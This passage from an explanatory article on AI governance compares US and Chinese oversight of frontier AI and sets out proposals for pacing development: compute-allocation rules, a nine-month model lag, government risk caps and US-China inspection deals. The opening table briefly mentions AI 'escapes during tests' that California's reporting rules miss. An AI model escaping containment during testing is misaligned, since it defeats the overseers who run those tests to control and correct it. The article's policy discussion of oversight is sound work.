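| Report accidents | Make developers report them | No federal duty, and California's misses many escapes during tests | A duty to report serious network incidents, but none aimed at AI tests |
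| Test before release | Obtain the model and understand the results | By agreement with companies | Required for public services, but mostly about content |
| Limit training runs | Know who has the chips, and order a run to stop | No statute for either | No public limit, though the government could probably impose one quickly |
| Slow down research | See inside the laboratories | Outside evaluators at some companies, by invitation | No public arrangement |

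*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that could fill the last two gaps. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A second rule would require companies to use, for example, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results. That would leave at most 5 percent for private work on stronger models, compared with the 50 percent that Gan assumes for companies at full speed.

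A third rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Under a fourth, outside assessors would estimate the danger and the government would cap it, perhaps at a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month, which would still allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year. The authors like this rule best, although it depends on judgements that a careless or malicious government could abuse.

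In Plan A, the international deal came before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there. Domestic limits would also slow China somewhat, since its companies would have less to copy, and would give auditors practice before the same methods had to satisfy a rival. Lifland and colleagues believe Washington could require pacing almost immediately. Leicht wants supporters to work out enforcement first, before politicians turn to a bad version.

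Leicht and Singer say companies first have to agree on what counts as paced development and how to check it. The government then has to remove legal barriers to coordination and turn the industry's standard into law, so that no large developer can opt out. Trump has shown little interest, and Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

The two governments would be unreliable partners in different ways. China would want any American promise backed by a statute, so that the next president couldn't simply drop it. China has few independent courts or journalists who could show outsiders whether it was keeping its word, so the United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres, including the government's. It would have to open its own data centres to inspectors in return.

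Congress could write the condition into the law. The law's limits on AI companies would take effect once the president certified that China had adopted matching limits and admitted inspectors, and would lapse if China stopped complying. One precedent is discouraging. When the United States and China signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation in 1985, Congress made it depend on a presidential certification about China's conduct, and no president gave that certification until 1998.
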